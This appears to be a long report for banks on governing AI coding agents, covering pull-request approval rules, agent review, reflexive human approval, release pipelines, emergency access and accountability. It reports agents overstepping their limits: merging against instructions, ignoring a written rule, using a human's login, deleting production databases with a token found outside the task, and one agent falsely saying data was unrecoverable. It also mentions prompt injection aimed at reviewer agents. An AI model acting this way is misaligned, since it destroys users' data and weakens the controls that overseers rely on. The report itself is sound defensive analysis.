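Neither the author of a pull request nor the person who requested the change should approve it. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, but it states a rule against approval by the requester only for its own Copilot agent. A bank that uses another agent can require two approvals, so that at least one comes from someone other than the requester, but this roughly doubles the reviewing.

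An approval should also lapse when the code changes. If the code owner approves the upgrade at ten o'clock and the agent pushes a fix at eleven, the approval covers code that the owner has not seen. GitHub can cancel approvals whenever new commits arrive, but an administrator has to turn this on. The setting matters more with agents that keep working after they open a pull request. Anthropic's `/ship` command watches a pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks, conflicts and review comments, according to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026). With the setting on, every fix would cancel the existing approvals, so reviewers save time by waiting until the agent has dealt with the failed checks.

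These conditions do not restrict who may merge a change that meets them, so the bank still has to deny the agent permission to merge.

A bank can set these rules once for the whole company. Administrators of a single repository can add to GitHub's company-wide rulesets but not override them, so a team with a deadline cannot drop the required approval. Some accounts may still have permission to bypass a ruleset. GitHub recommends checking the audit log for bypasses, which a bank should do on a schedule as well as after an incident.

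### A written rule and a server permission

*Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes what happened when the same rule existed first in a file and then on the server. Duncan Grazier is the only person working on Whelk, a program that runs on phones, computers and a server. His agents write the code, open the changes, run the checks and answer the reviews. The repository received 2,364 commits in its first 108 days, and 1,551 of them listed a model as co-author.

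Grazier had instructed the agents never to merge changes, but one did on 24 September. Four days later he enforced the rule through server permissions, so an agent that tries to merge now gets the response "permission denied". As of mid-November, no agent had merged a change after that.

Another of his rules, that agents write no comments in the code, existed only as a sentence in a file. He gave them the rule in August, and seven weeks later he found about 1,200 new comments. He says that each was a small, defensible exception, and that agents can usually find a good local reason to depart from a written rule.

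This is one person's account of his own project, and he also sells advice on managing agents. He does not report how often agents tried to merge after the change. But the conclusion does not depend on a large sample, because the server refuses an agent's request to merge whatever the agent's reason. The permission works only if the server can distinguish agents from people. It would not have stopped the agents at Bashi AI, because they used the technical lead's login.

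Whelk's agents also cannot close a task, choose the next one or start a release. A panel of reviewer agents reads every change, but its verdict is only advisory.

### What Copilot and Claude may approve

In late August 2026, GitHub let Copilot automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including those from GitHub's own cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub also removed a size limit of 300 files and 20,000 lines.

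On 1 September, GitHub added approvals to Copilot reviews. Every review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't affect whether the change can be merged. If an administrator allows it, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts towards the number required to merge. New commits cancel that approval.

GitHub lets administrators control Copilot's approvals at three levels. A company can keep them off everywhere or let each of its organizations decide. An organization can allow them in all, selected or none of its repositories, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators, who can also limit Copilot to certain file paths. Smith suggests that a team could let Copilot approve changes to documentation and test data while people keep authority over login and payment code.

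The announcement does not exclude pull requests from GitHub's agent, Copilot. A bank that turns approvals on and requires only one should therefore test whether Copilot can write a change and also give it the only approval it needs.

Anthropic launched Claude Ship in November with three agents. Code Review looks for bugs, PR Steward deals with failed checks and review comments, and Claude Approvals reports who still has to approve. The last two are in beta. Osmani says the customer still decides whether a change can merge, through branch rules and a policy file. But if the bank has set pull requests to merge automatically, Claude's approval may be the last condition to be met before a change merges.

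Developers can use the `/ship` command before an administrator has turned on any of these agents. It pushes the code and opens the pull request under the developer's name. It does not commit files whose names suggest secrets, or files that set rules for agents and pipelines, such as anything in the `.github` folder. This precaution is sensible but applies only to Anthropic's tool, so a bank that wants the same limit for every agent has to put a code-owner rule on those files.

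Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes the policy file in the repository. Each rule covers certain files and sets how many people must approve a change to them and whether Claude may approve it or only comment. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the main version, so a pull request cannot loosen the rules that apply to it. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier, a model that rates how risky the change is.

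Anthropic lists several ways in which a change can merge when nobody except its author has looked at it:

- The bank has not made the Claude Approvals check a required one on GitHub, so the check only reports.
- The policy asks for one person, and the author counts as that person.
- The policy asks for no people, and a bot wrote the change.
- GitHub requires one approval and accepts Claude's.

Claude can also approve an unreviewed change, unless the policy makes its approval depend on a successful Code Review. An administrator could therefore be wrong to assume that Claude checked a change it approved.

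| | Copilot approvals | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Public preview | Public beta |
| Who can turn them on | Administrators | Anyone who can merge a policy file, once the organization meets the prerequisites |
| Who can forbid them | Company or organization administrators | An owner of the Claude organization, for all repositories |
| Limits by file | In the repository's settings | In the policy file |

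The second row is a problem for a bank because a developer with permission to merge could turn on Claude Approvals in a repository without a decision from whoever oversees agents. A bank that has not yet decided whether to use the product should first have an owner turn it off for the organization, which keeps it off even if somebody merges a policy file. Banks that manage their own encryption keys cannot use the product.

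Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, supports the idea but criticises a permissive starter policy for failing to protect the files that steer agents. Those files shape every later session, so a bad line in one can do more harm than a bad line in a report. Mawer also argues that classifiers should only add reviewers to a change, never remove them. This is a good rule for a bank because the change still gets its ordinary review if hostile text in a pull request misleads the classifier.

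### The dispute over approval by a person

Grazier lets agents look for problems but not decide whether a problem is acceptable, because that decision often depends on facts outside the code. An agent may well notice if the library upgrade changes how the payments service treats a payment dated on a public holiday. Whether the new behaviour is acceptable depends on what the bank has promised its clients, which may not be recorded in the repository.

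A reviewing agent can also fail in ways that a person does not. An attacker can hide an instruction to approve the change in a code comment or variable name. If the same model wrote the code, it may miss the kind of mistake it tends to make. When an approved change causes harm, the bank needs a person who can answer for the approval, and Smith notes that a tool can't do that.

Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues the opposite in *The End of Code Review*: human review protects less than it seems to. Studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of a change, and rarely catch deep logic errors. Review also takes up 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and authors often wait more than a day for a useful response.

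On this view, agents make the problem worse by producing hundreds of plausible lines at a time. Reviewers approve the code because it looks right, the tests pass and a real examination would take too long. Review then adds cost and delay without protecting the organisation. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and call on a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

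Monperrus concedes that hostile instructions remain an unsolved problem for agents that review code. To catch defects that one reviewer might miss, the paper proposes running several independent agents, possibly on different models, and requiring them to agree. Models from the same family may write security flaws and then overlook them in review, so the paper also proposes using review models that specialise in security. It would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

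That exception narrows the dispute considerably. It would probably cover the payments service, even though the paper lists dependency updates among the changes that agents can approve. Monperrus and Grazier still disagree about code such as the internal reporting tool. Monperrus would let an agent approve most changes to it. Grazier rejects any class of work that ships on tests alone, and he forbids his agents to propose such a class.

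Monperrus's paper presents no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems, whereas a reviewer has to find problems that nobody has noticed. Its point about careless approval is stronger, because it applies to any bank that counts approvals without checking how carefully people give them.

### Results from open-source projects

Two studies examined how maintainers of public projects treated agents' pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted closed pull requests in Python projects up to November 2025. Li and colleagues compared 7,122 pull requests by agents in popular projects up to June 2025 with 6,628 by people. Agents have improved quickly since then, so the figures are better evidence about reviewers than about what agents can do now.

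| Author of the change | Merged, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged, Li and colleagues | Median time to acceptance, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 90% | 65% | 18 minutes |
| Claude Code | 76% | 53% | 6.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 69% | 38% | 17.2 hours |
| Cursor | 54% | 51% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 38% | 49% | 2.2 hours |
| People | Not compared here | 77% | 3.9 hours |

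The two merge columns do not show a trend, because the studies chose projects differently and the second column also includes pull requests that were still open. A high merge rate also does not prove that the code is good. Maintainers accepted half of Codex's merged changes within 18 minutes, and Li and colleagues point out that such speed may reflect superficial review. No review was recorded for 58% of the agents' pull requests and 75% of those by people.

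The figures for Devin matter most to Goldman and Citi, which chose it. Maintainers in the Python projects rejected more than three in five of its pull requests. A bank sets its own tasks and may see a very different rate, but a similar rate would mean its reviewers were keeping out a lot of unwanted code.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, checking how often each group was linked to commits that introduced bugs. They found that the agents' changes were no more prone to defects than people's.

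Supporters of approval by agents can fairly say that this gives no reason to distrust accepted code just because an agent wrote it. But both groups contain only changes that maintainers had merged, which leaves out the 2,135 rejected changes, where the gate made a difference. Testing whether a person's approval is necessary would require sending similar changes through with and without it and comparing the faults, which neither study did.

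### How well agents check other agents' work

Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further than most towards review by agents. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team now tries to minimise human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (merged changes it has to undo). Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. According to paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, several agents look for bugs in each change, other agents vote on the findings, and the team's system posts only those that survive. A separate security review and the required tests can each block the merge. A classifier then sets how many people must review the change, which can be zero.

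From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is the best published result for the approach, and it comes from a working product. However, it is a before-and-after comparison at the company that sells the reviewer, and the models were also improving during that period. The revert rate also excludes faults that nobody noticed.

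A fall in the share of merges that are reverted can also give a bank false comfort, because the number of reverts may still rise. If merges doubled and the share reverted fell by 40%, the number of reverts would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). A bank whose customers are affected by each faulty release needs to track the number as well as the share.

Review by agents can also take a lot of effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request on the team that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, with the reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predated the change.

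Paddo objects mainly that every reviewer in this process is Claude. In his logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). One developer's logs can't establish a general rate, and he may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. He also doesn't compare the result with a second review by Claude. The result still suggests that a clean review from one model is weak evidence that a change is sound, which supports Monperrus's proposal to require several reviewers to agree.

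The tools encourage banks to use the same vendor's bots to write and review a change. In Li and colleagues' data, Copilot's review bot carried out 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's own pull requests. A bank that wants an independent check has to deliberately choose a reviewer from another vendor, which gives a second company access to the code.

The strongest evidence against relying on human approval is a trial at Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, reported in Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026). The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. The 13.6% should not be applied to code review, because the testers were approving single commands during a session, which is quicker and more repetitive than reading a pull request. Attackers can, however, adapt to an automated check, as the hijacking of Claude Code's auto mode showed in August.

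The evidence better supports adding agents to the review process than removing people from it. On the payments service, a review agent from a different vendor could examine each change first, and a code owner would still have to approve it. On the reporting tool, the bank could let an agent approve changes to documentation and count how many it later has to revert. If agents both approve and merge such changes, the deployment has moved from T2 to T3, and its profile should record that.

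### Detecting reflexive approval

Review gradually becomes a formality. A reviewer reads the agent's first twenty changes closely and finds little wrong. The next hundred also pass their tests, more are waiting, and approving takes one click. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of automation research that found people who supervise a reliable system become slower to react and more inclined to accept what it does. This effect is likely to be stronger with better agents.

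Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, looked at one week of sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which asks permission before some of its actions. Users approved 97.1% of the requests, and in 13.4% of sessions they had turned the requests off from the start. It is hard to tell from the approval rate alone whether people had stopped reading the requests or whether nearly all the requests were fine.

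For this reason Hsu and colleagues judge a deployment by several signs in the approval log:

| Sign | What suggests reflexive approval | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Reviewers approve large changes as fast as small ones | The reviewer had already read the code elsewhere |
| Edit rate | Reviewers almost never ask for a correction | Another agent fixed the faults before the review |
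| Rejection rate | Reviewers almost never refuse a change | The tasks are narrow and the agent does them well |

The time between a review request and its approval can make a brief review look thorough, because it includes the hours the change spent waiting. The time between the reviewer first viewing the change and approving it is more useful, although a reviewer can leave the page open without reading it. Both measures are meaningless if agents can submit approvals through the reviewer's account.

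A planted error avoids most of these ambiguities because the bank knows the reviewer should reject it. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting proposals that are materially wrong but harmless, and intercepting them before they take effect. In code review, a small team could prepare a library upgrade that swaps the day and month in some payment dates, and submit it as an ordinary pull request from an agent. A required check controlled by that team would block the merge even if everyone approved it. The reviewer would learn about the test afterwards.

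A precise estimate of how often reviewers catch planted errors requires many cases. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly lie between about 36% and 81%. A single reviewer will see far too few for a fair personal score, so the bank should pool the results by team and use them to judge the review process. Hsu and colleagues likewise call for labour protections and safeguards against using these measurements to punish people. Reviewers who worry about missing a planted error may also start to reject good changes.

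The bank can send the same planted errors to its review agents to compare them directly with human reviewers on its own code, a comparison none of the published studies provides. If the agents catch more errors than people do in the reporting tool, the case for letting them approve changes there becomes much stronger.

On Hsu and colleagues' scale, a deployment configured as T2 counts as T3 once the log shows that reviewers consistently approve changes by reflex. The bank must then either restore real review or justify the higher tier. It can restore review by making reviewers engage with particular risks, for example by having them explain in their own words what a change to a payment limit does before the server accepts their approval. Hsu and colleagues set no thresholds for the signs of reflexive approval and say that these signs still need testing in the field. Nobody yet knows whether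 catching planted errors predicts how reviewers will handle a real and unusual fault.

### How many changes a team can read

Reviewers may approve changes carelessly mainly because they have too little time for the number they receive. Suppose a team of eight engineers sets aside five hours each per week for review, or 40 hours in total. A careful first review of an agent's change takes 30 minutes. Reviewers send back 40% of the changes, and each of those needs another 15 minutes of review after the agent pushes its correction, because the new code cancels the approval.

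If H is the hours available, t the time for a first review, r the share sent back and s the time for a second look, the number of changes the team can review in a week is:

N = H ÷ (t + r × s)

Each change takes 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 36 minutes on average, or 0.6 hours, so the team can review 40 ÷ 0.6, or about 66, changes a week.

Now suppose the agents submit 120 changes a week, which would need 72 hours of review. Something has to give.

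| What the team does | Changes people review each week | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to 40 careful hours | 66 | The queue grows by 54 changes a week |
| Reviews everything carefully | 120 | Each engineer spends nine hours on review instead of five |
| Reviews everything in 40 hours | 120 | Each change gets 20 minutes instead of 36 |
| Has an agent review first, so that people send back only 10% | 76 | The queue still grows by 44 changes a week |
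| Lets agents approve the rest | 66 | 54 changes a week merge without a person |
| Limits what agents may submit | 66 | The bank gets less code from its agents |

A team that makes no decision will probably end up in the third row, because nobody has to announce the move. The server still records a person's approval on every change, so the difference shows only in the time per change. A bank that does not measure that time will believe it is still in the second row.

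Having an agent review a change first helps less than one might hope, because it shortens the second look but not the first. Smaller changes can help more if they take less time to understand. Grazier keeps each change under 1,500 handwritten lines, works on one branch at a time, and treats a long queue as a sign that his changes are too large.

Agents would have to approve more than the obviously safe changes. In the data from Li and colleagues, documentation and tests made up about 15% of Devin's pull requests and 31% of Codex's. At those rates, agents could take over 18 or 37 of the 120 changes, but the team needs to hand over 54. The rest would have to be bug fixes and features. Even changes to tests are not always safe, because a weaker test can let a later fault through.

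Stricter rules, by contrast, add review time. If 20 of the 120 changes concern the payments service and each needs a second approver, the team needs another 12 hours, bringing the total to 84.

The numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. Hsu and colleagues note that the payments company Stripe reports merging more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week after human review. At 36 minutes each, reviewing 1,300 pull requests would take 780 hours a week, which is all the review time of 156 engineers under the assumptions above.

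The safest starting point for a bank is the last row of the table, in which the software that assigns tasks refuses to start a new one while too many of the team's pull requests are waiting for review. This reduces output somewhat, but the bank can raise the limit when the approval log and the planted errors show that reviewers are still reading what they approve.

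## Keeping agents out of pipelines and production

Citi does not let its agents deploy code, and the sample profile for a coding agent from Hsu and colleagues also prohibits deployment. Enforcing this rule requires withholding production logins from the agent, but that is not enough, because the pipeline has its own login and follows instructions stored in repositories. An agent that can change those instructions can affect live systems without signing in to them. It may also find a working password or token that someone left within its reach.

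A bank therefore needs to limit the changes an agent can cause as well as the systems it can log in to. It could rule that no agent may start or approve a release, change a live database, or alter the servers and access rules that production depends on. The rule should apply whether the agent uses its own account, the pipeline or another credential it can reach. The agent's code can still get to production, but only in a release that a person has approved.

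### Indirect paths to production

The pipeline definition, the file that lists the pipeline's steps, is usually in the same repository as the program. On GitHub, a bank can withhold the "Workflows" permission from the agent's app, and GitHub then rejects any change the agent tries to save to this file. On a code server without such a permission, the bank can keep the release steps in a separate repository that the agent cannot change. In both cases, a person has to make legitimate changes to the pipeline, such as moving the build to a newer version of the programming language.

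Even when the pipeline's definition is protected, an agent can still affect what the pipeline runs, because the build also runs the program's tests, scripts and libraries. An agent needs to be able to change at least some of these to be useful. The bank should therefore split the build and the release into separate jobs on separate machines. The build job runs the repository's code and has no access to production. The release job has that access but only follows a fixed procedure to deploy the finished program.

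Many companies also describe their servers, networks and access rules in files called infrastructure code. A tool compares these files with the existing systems and changes the systems to match. For some edits that look minor, the tool deletes a resource and creates a new one, which rarely matters for a web server but can destroy a database.

An agent can safely draft infrastructure code as long as it cannot apply that code. The infrastructure tool can first produce a preview of everything the code would add, alter or delete. A person approves the preview, and the release system then applies exactly those changes. Cloud services also offer deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion of a database until someone turns it off. This helps when a reviewer has skimmed a long preview, provided the agent cannot turn the setting off.

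A database migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column for a new payment reference. Some programs run their migrations automatically when a new version starts, so an ordinary release can change the live database. Restoring the previous version of the program does not bring back a column that a migration deleted.

To close this path, the bank can give the payments service a login that reads and writes payments but cannot change the database's structure. A second login, which only the release system holds, runs the migrations, and a database specialist approves each one. The bank can also split a risky migration in two. The first release adds the new column, and a later release, approved separately, deletes the old one once nothing uses it. This takes longer, but engineers can undo the first step without losing data.

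The release job needs a credential for production, and some build systems store one permanently. It is safer to have a separate service check which repository, branch and procedure each release request comes from, then issue a new credential for that release that expires within minutes. Where the bank still stores release secrets on the code server, it should deny agents permission to replace them and require a person's approval before a job can use them.

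Test environments become a path to production when someone connects them to live data or copies a production password into them. Teams have an understandable reason to do this, because many tests of a payments service need an environment close to the deployed one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses end-to-end tests of AI agents, which follow a task through every part of a system. These tests typically need such an environment too.

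The bank can give the test environment the same programs and settings as production but keep its data and network separate. A production password accidentally left in the test environment is then much less dangerous, because the test machines cannot reach the system that accepts it.

### From a merged pipeline change to the release credential

Suppose the date library's new version requires a newer version of the programming language, so the agent updates the payments service's code and pipeline definition. While rearranging the pipeline's steps, it mistakenly makes the build job request the release credential, which only the release job should have, but the tests still pass.

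Two controls should stop this before the merge: the agent should have no permission to edit the file, and the team that runs the pipeline should have to approve changes to it. The table assumes that both failed because the agent's token was too broad and the reviewer checked only the language version. It follows the merged change and assumes at each stage that all earlier controls have failed.

| Stage after the merge | Control that would stop the change there |
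|---|---|
| The pipeline reads the new definition | A check stored outside the repository compares the jobs that request production access with an approved list, and stops the run |
| The build job asks for production access | The server holds the job until a named person approves it, and that person notices that it is not the release job |
| The request reaches the service that issues credentials | The service issues them only to the release procedure in the pipeline team's own repository, so it refuses |
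| The build job holds the credential and runs the library's code | The bank's network blocks connections from build machines to production |
| The build job reaches production | The credential can replace the payments program but cannot read or delete the database, which limits the damage |

The credential service's refusal is probably the most dependable of these controls because it works even if no one notices the mistake. A person who approves dozens of releases a day may miss it and approve the release. But the service's rules are often written as infrastructure code, so the bank has to keep agents from changing the repository that holds them.

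The last two controls matter because a malicious library would be running on the same machine as a working production credential.

### Cases in which agents damaged live systems

No bank appears to have publicly reported that one of its coding agents damaged a live system. The closest account is Platform Engineering's story of the agent that deleted a service and its audit logs at an unnamed financial institution. The better documented cases below did not happen at banks.

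In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds programs that Replit then hosts, when the agent deleted data from his live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had been working in development and said the deletion "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). The agent's development session must have had permission to change live data.

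Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him he could not. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a post in which he wrote that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, had worked. Anyone handling such an incident should check the backups directly before accepting an agent's statement that the data is gone.

Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database and gives the published program a separate one. To look at live data, the agent uses a read-only copy, according to Replit's *Development and production*. That arrangement would have prevented the deletion, but a bank would also have to mask client data in the copy so that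 the agent could not read it.

Amazon's case is the only one in dispute. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a Financial Times report, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage at AWS, the company's cloud business. Engineers had given the agent operator-level permissions, and no rule required a second person to review its changes. The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

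Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool. It said the December 2025 interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it and denied that there had been a second event. An AWS spokesperson said Kiro requests authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

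The two versions lead to much the same conclusion for a bank setting permissions. Both attribute the outage to an agent or a user having more access than the work required, and Amazon's remedy was to require peer review for production access. An overly broad role is more dangerous when an agent holds it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but a person is less likely to delete and rebuild a customer-facing system as a routine fix.

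The most detailed case is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. About nine seconds later, PocketOS had lost its production database (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

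The agent had found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The hosting company, Railway, offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes for Railway that its token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

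PocketOS lost new customer sign-ups and three months of reservations, and the disruption lasted 30 hours. After the deletion, the backups on the volume also appeared to be gone. Railway kept separate disaster backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane. Most of the disruption therefore came before the right person knew about the problem. A bank's recovery plan should include a way to reach its hosting provider's senior engineers at any hour.

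Railway already delayed deletions for 48 hours when a customer made them on its website, but not when a program sent the same request directly. It has since extended the delay to direct requests and to the deletion of backups. A bank should check its own systems for the same gap, since agents mostly send requests directly, and a confirmation box on a web page doesn't stop those requests.

Antipov reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026) that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The case apparently involved a database migration. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and the backups recovered only part of the data.

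Partial recovery is a common enough risk that Supabase, a database hosting company, advises customers to restore a backup to a new project every month as practice and check that the data is intact. A bank should also protect its backups with a credential that no agent, pipeline or ordinary administrator can use, so that a single mistaken command cannot delete both the data and the backups.

These four cases became public because they were dramatic, so they are weak evidence of how often agents damage live systems. But in three of them, the agent was working on development or test systems, or acting on the assumption that it was, when it damaged production. Only the AWS agent had a role apparently meant for the live service. The connection between test and live systems therefore deserves at least as much attention as the release process.

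### The bank outages of November 2026

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan all had outages in the same week of November 2026. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Washington Sun report in which anonymous sources said bank executives had privately given members of Congress a similar explanation.

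Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has also blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for the recent outages. It is unclear from that wording how much of the patching AI did. None of these explanations shows that a coding agent wrote or released a faulty patch, so the outages are evidence about rushed changes rather than about agents with access to production.

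Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, Stanciuc writes. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. With so many flaws to patch, a bank will be tempted to let agents release some of the patches.

### Pressure for emergency exceptions

Regulators have added to the urgency. In July 2026 the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, wrote to their chief executives about the need to repair known weaknesses swiftly. It asked for action plans by 31 October, according to *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks* that the request covers the European units of Goldman Sachs, Citi,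 JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley.

The ECB (2026) also postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to give banks more time for this work. AFME, a trade body for European financial markets, wants supervisors to go further and let firms accept more downtime when they need to patch. The postponement and AFME's proposal both make it easier to justify moving faster than the usual checks allow, though neither would put agents into production.

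There is a reasonable argument for letting agents release patches without waiting for human review. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams cannot always test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. He compared the resulting outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. If an agent can write and release a patch in an hour, customers are exposed for less time than if the patch waits two days for a reviewer.

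Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, gave Forlini a different explanation. He said AI finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. If Shah is right, releasing patches faster would cause more outages. An agent is better used to speed up the work before the release, by tracing which programs depend on the patched one and writing tests for them.

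A bank probably does not need to give agents access to production to release urgent patches quickly. It can keep reviewers and release approvers on call and move an urgent patch to the front of the queue, so a person still decides when the patch is released. If the program allows it, the bank can also release the patch to a small share of customers first and wait for errors before continuing.

### Three forms of emergency access

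Outages are a harder case because the evidence is often available only in production. Suppose the payments service starts rejecting payments an hour after the date library upgrade. An engineer wants an agent to find out why and perhaps fix the problem. The bank could give the agent one of three forms of access.

| | Read-only logs | Time-limited access approved by a person | Pre-approved reversible actions |
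|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Searches the logs and suggests a cause | Runs commands on the affected service, each with approval | Chooses from a short list, such as returning to the previous version |
| Tier | T0 | T2 | T3 or T4 |
| Main advantage | The agent cannot change anything | It can deal with a fault nobody foresaw | It works fastest |
| Main risk | Logs may contain client data or hostile text | The person approves a harmful command under pressure | An action turns out not to be reversible |

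Read-only access to logs is the best starting point. For example, the agent could report that every rejected payment has a date in a particular format and that the errors began with the latest release. An engineer would then restore the previous version of the service with one command. This takes a few minutes longer than letting the agent act by itself, but the diagnosis usually takes longer than running the command.

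Payment logs can contain names and account numbers, as well as text that customers write, such as payment references. The bank should therefore give the agent a masked copy of the logs and should not let it send anything outside the bank while it reads them. With a copy, the agent also does not need a login to the machine where the service runs.

Time-limited access is suitable when the logs are not enough to diagnose a fault. The bank issues a credential that covers only the payments service and expires after, say, 30 minutes. Because it expires, nobody has to remember to cancel it, but the time limit does little to limit what the agent can destroy: the agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds. The credential therefore also has to block deletion, changes to the database's structure and changes to permissions.

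Hsu and colleagues require a system at T2 to show the person which specific resource each action will affect. This matters more than usual in an outage, because a tired engineer learns much less from a request to "restart the database" than from one that names the live payments database and the number of payments in progress. A second engineer who is not trying to fix the fault is better placed to refuse a bad command than the engineer who asked the agent for help.

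With pre-approved actions, the agent has no login to production. It sends a request to the release system, which accepts only actions on an approved list and carries them out with its own credential. For the payments service, the list might include returning to the previous version, adding a server and switching off a new feature. The release system should also limit how often the agent can use each action, since an agent that restarts a service every two minutes can prolong an outage.

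Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances. Returning to the previous version is safe if the release only upgraded a library. If the release also included a migration that deleted a database column, the old version may fail to start, or may write incorrect records. Restarting a service while it is sending a batch of payments could send some of them twice, unless the service recognises duplicates. The release system therefore needs to check these conditions itself before it acts, and pass the request to a person if it cannot confirm them.

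An agent that uses the list and calls an engineer when it is unsure is working at T3. Hsu and colleagues say the risk at that tier lies in the handover, because the engineer joins late and has to understand both the fault and what the agent has already done. The request for help should come with the release system's own record of the agent's actions. At T4, the tested safe state for the payments service could be to hold new payments in a queue until an engineer arrives.

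Agents should not be allowed to change branch rules, even in an emergency. Agents at Bashi AI made some of their changes to these rules under an emergency procedure. If engineers need to suspend a control during an outage, a person should do it from an account the agent cannot use, and the control should come back on automatically after a fixed time. The bank should also count how often each team uses emergency access, because a team that needs it every week is using it as its ordinary release process.

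## Assigning responsibility when agent-written code fails

A faulty change can reach customers even when a person approves every release, because the reviewer may miss the fault. The bank then has to repair the damage and decide who is responsible. It cannot discipline an agent or recover money from one, so responsibility falls on the people and companies around the agent. If the bank has not divided that responsibility in advance, it will have to do so after an incident, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

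### An invented failure: payments sent twice

Suppose some payments fail because an outside payment network is slow to reply, and a developer asks the agent to fix this. The agent changes the payments service to resend a payment if the network has not replied within ten seconds. But the new code gives each attempt a new reference number, so the network treats the second attempt as a separate payment. The tests pass because their simulated network either replies at once or never receives the payment. The code owner approves the change, and another engineer approves the release.

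Nothing goes wrong for three weeks. Then the network slows down on a busy payday, and the service sends 3,000 payments twice. The duplicates come to $2.4 million. The bank refunds its customers the same day and asks the recipients to return the money, but a month later $300,000 is still missing.

| Party | Basis of responsibility | Likely defence | What would test the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who set the task | Chose the task and put the result forward | The agent wrote the code and a code owner approved it | The wording of the task; whether the developer read the change |
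| Approver | Accepted the change as fit to merge | The tests passed and the queue was too long for close reading | Time spent on the change; whether the approver had asked for help |
| Owner of the payments service | Decides which protections the service needs | Nobody said that agents were changing how the service sends payments | The list of permitted tasks; whether anything compared payments requested with payments sent |
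| Technology executive | Oversees the controls and the suppliers | The rules were sound and staff did not follow them | The reports the executive received and the response to them |
| Bank | Owes customers correct payments and supervisors adequate controls | The controls were reasonable and the fault was unusual | Whether the controls worked in practice |
| Vendor | Supplied the agent under a contract | The contract leaves checking to the bank | The contract; whether the product behaved as the vendor promised |

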